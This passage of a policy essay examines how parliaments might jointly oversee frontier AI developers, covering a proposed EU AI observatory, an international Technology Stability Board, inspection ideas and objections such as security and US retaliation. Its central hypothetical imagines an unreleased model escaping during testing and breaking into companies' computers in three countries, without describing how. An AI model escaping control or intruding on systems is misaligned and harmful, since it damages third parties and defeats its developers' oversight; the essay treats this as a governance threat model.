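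On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution proposing an "AI observatory" to support its committees. The observatory's tasks would include evaluating AI laws after they take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). It is supposed to be budget-neutral, but people who can assess frontier models are expensive, so it may end up summarising tests done by others.

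Governments are discussing a separate body. Jim Balsillie suggested a "digital stability board" at the IGC's Ottawa session in 2019. Canada's government is now promoting an international Technology Stability Board for AI. By September, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 3 December, he said the world needed a board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The open letter to European leaders also backs the idea.

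The Financial Stability Board, which Balsillie took as his model, cannot bind its members and leaves them to put its recommendations into law. An AI board of this kind would therefore need parliaments to pass its recommendations, and they could ask for something in return, such as a yearly public report and an official who must answer their committees' questions.

Some MEPs want inspectors with stronger powers. Axel Voss proposed a system like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory tests and incident notification, while Sergey Lagodinsky called for an "AI restraint treaty" that includes the United States and China, according to Soares. Nuclear inspectors enter a country under an agreement with its government. AI inspectors would similarly need consent from the US and Chinese governments, and neither has shown much sign of giving it.

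The platform cases support having a secretariat, mainly because the International Grand Committee lacked one. But the Inter-Parliamentary Union has one and has apparently never questioned an AI developer. A company could ignore a secretariat without penalty, offer the secretariat's staff private briefings on condition that they kept quiet, or hire the best of them.

### An incident that affects three other countries

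Suppose the FRONTIER Act has become law. In February 2028 an American developer is testing an unreleased model when it escapes and breaks into the computers of companies in London, Toronto and Rotterdam. The developer reports this to the US Commerce Department, and committees of the British, Canadian and Dutch parliaments want the evidence. The first step below comes from the bill, and the others are inferences from how privacy regulators and the IGC worked.

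| Step | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | The developer tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours | The FRONTIER Act |
| 2. Preservation | The three committees ask the developer to keep its logs, and send it one list of questions | The developer's cooperation |
| 3. Transfer | The department shares the report with British, Canadian and EU bodies | An American gateway, and secrecy rules abroad |
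| 4. Analysis | Technical staff at those bodies agree on one account of the facts | A written agreement and access to the logs |
| 5. Private reading | A few members of each committee read the confidential version | Secrecy rules that bind every reader |
| 6. Hearing | One committee hosts the others and questions the developer | The host's powers |
| 7. Action | Each country decides on penalties or new laws | National or EU law |

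As the bill stands, the process would probably fail at the third step. The Commerce Department would have to limit access to the incident report to staff with a specific need to know, and the bill's summary mentions no way to share it abroad. Congress might learn of the incident only from the report due by 1 January 2029, which would not name the developer.

The Dutch parliament would then have the best alternative, because the European Commission can question the developer directly. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed afterwards. Dutch MPs could not demand the answers from Brussels, but their government might brief them privately. Aerdts has offered confidential briefings on the country's dependence on foreign technology.

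British MPs could ask the AI Security Institute about the break-in, but it would know only what the developer chose to share. They could also order the developer's London staff to produce any papers held in London. Canada's privacy commissioner could investigate if the break-in exposed personal information, and could share evidence with the British privacy regulator through their existing gateway. Otherwise, Canadian ministers might have to rely on persuasion, as they did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

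Each of the three parliaments would have part of the information. They could compare what they were free to publish, but the most useful details might be confidential in all three countries.

If Congress had created a gateway, the technical staff could write two versions of the account. The public version would cover what the model did, when the developer found out, whom the developer told and what it changed. The confidential version would add logs and test results. Neither version needs to explain exactly how the model escaped, because members can judge the developer's conduct without those details and an attacker could use them.

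London would be a sensible place for the hearing if the developer had a large office there, but the engineers who ran the test would probably be in California, and the British committee could not force them to come. The Dutch members might gain the most from attending, because they could use the answers to press the Commission to fine the developer. Britain and Canada might have no penalty to impose unless they had passed new laws by then.

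### Objections to joint oversight

Security is a serious concern. In 2018 the Commons published Facebook emails that a Californian court had sealed, a precedent developers can cite. If four committees the size of the British one shared a document, 44 politicians and their staff could read it. Limiting access to two members from each committee, one from the government's side and one from the opposition, would reduce the number of politicians to eight. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require their auditors to read documents on site and restrict the notes they take, and committees could accept the same conditions. Some risk would remain, so committees should see only evidence that justifies it, which would rarely include how to reproduce a dangerous capability.

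Smaller countries could reasonably object that a few rich parliaments were deciding for everyone. But the system could share questions, transcripts and public findings with all countries and limit confidential evidence to those an incident affected. The 21 governments that called for tighter control of AI in September 2026 also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations, according to Stanciuc. A shared secretariat could provide some of that help.

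The more countries take part, the more likely one of them will misuse what it learns. A government could use details of a security flaw to attack other countries, or use reports about dangerous users to find its critics. An Australian judge had a similar worry about worldwide removal orders. Gateways can exclude personal data, limit how recipients use the evidence and require consent before they pass it on, as Canada's privacy law does. These protections work only if the recipient keeps its word, so some governments should not get confidential evidence at all. Legislatures can still talk with those governments about common rules. According to Soares, the Irish MEP Michael McNamara told the European Parliament in October that talking to people "we don't agree with" meant talking to China.

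Joint work can also be slow, as it was in the 23andMe case. According to the Senedd delegation's report on the Kuala Lumpur conference, the Welsh politician Adam Price warned that parliaments could lose the "war on time" to AI. No country should have to wait for its partners before ordering a dangerous model off its own market. Sharing can come afterwards, with a deadline for each step. But acting alone will not always be enough. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders".

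American retaliation may be the hardest problem. In September the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI even as Canada and its partners called for stronger oversight, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Washington has already used tariffs and visa bans in disputes over platform rules, and with AI it could also restrict access to the models. It showed that it could do this when it cut off Anthropic's models in June, though everyone lost access and there is no sign that the aim was to punish foreign regulators. Aerdts judged that losing one model would do Dutch companies little direct harm for now because they had good alternatives, but conceded that Europe had no comparable model of its own and that a future ban might matter more.

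Legislatures could reduce the risk of American retaliation by asking for less. Washington could hardly call it censorship if a country required reports of break-ins at its own companies, since several American states already require similar reports, but it might retaliate anyway. A coalition would spread the harm only if its members had agreed beforehand to help whichever of them Washington singled out, and there are few examples of countries doing that in platform disputes.
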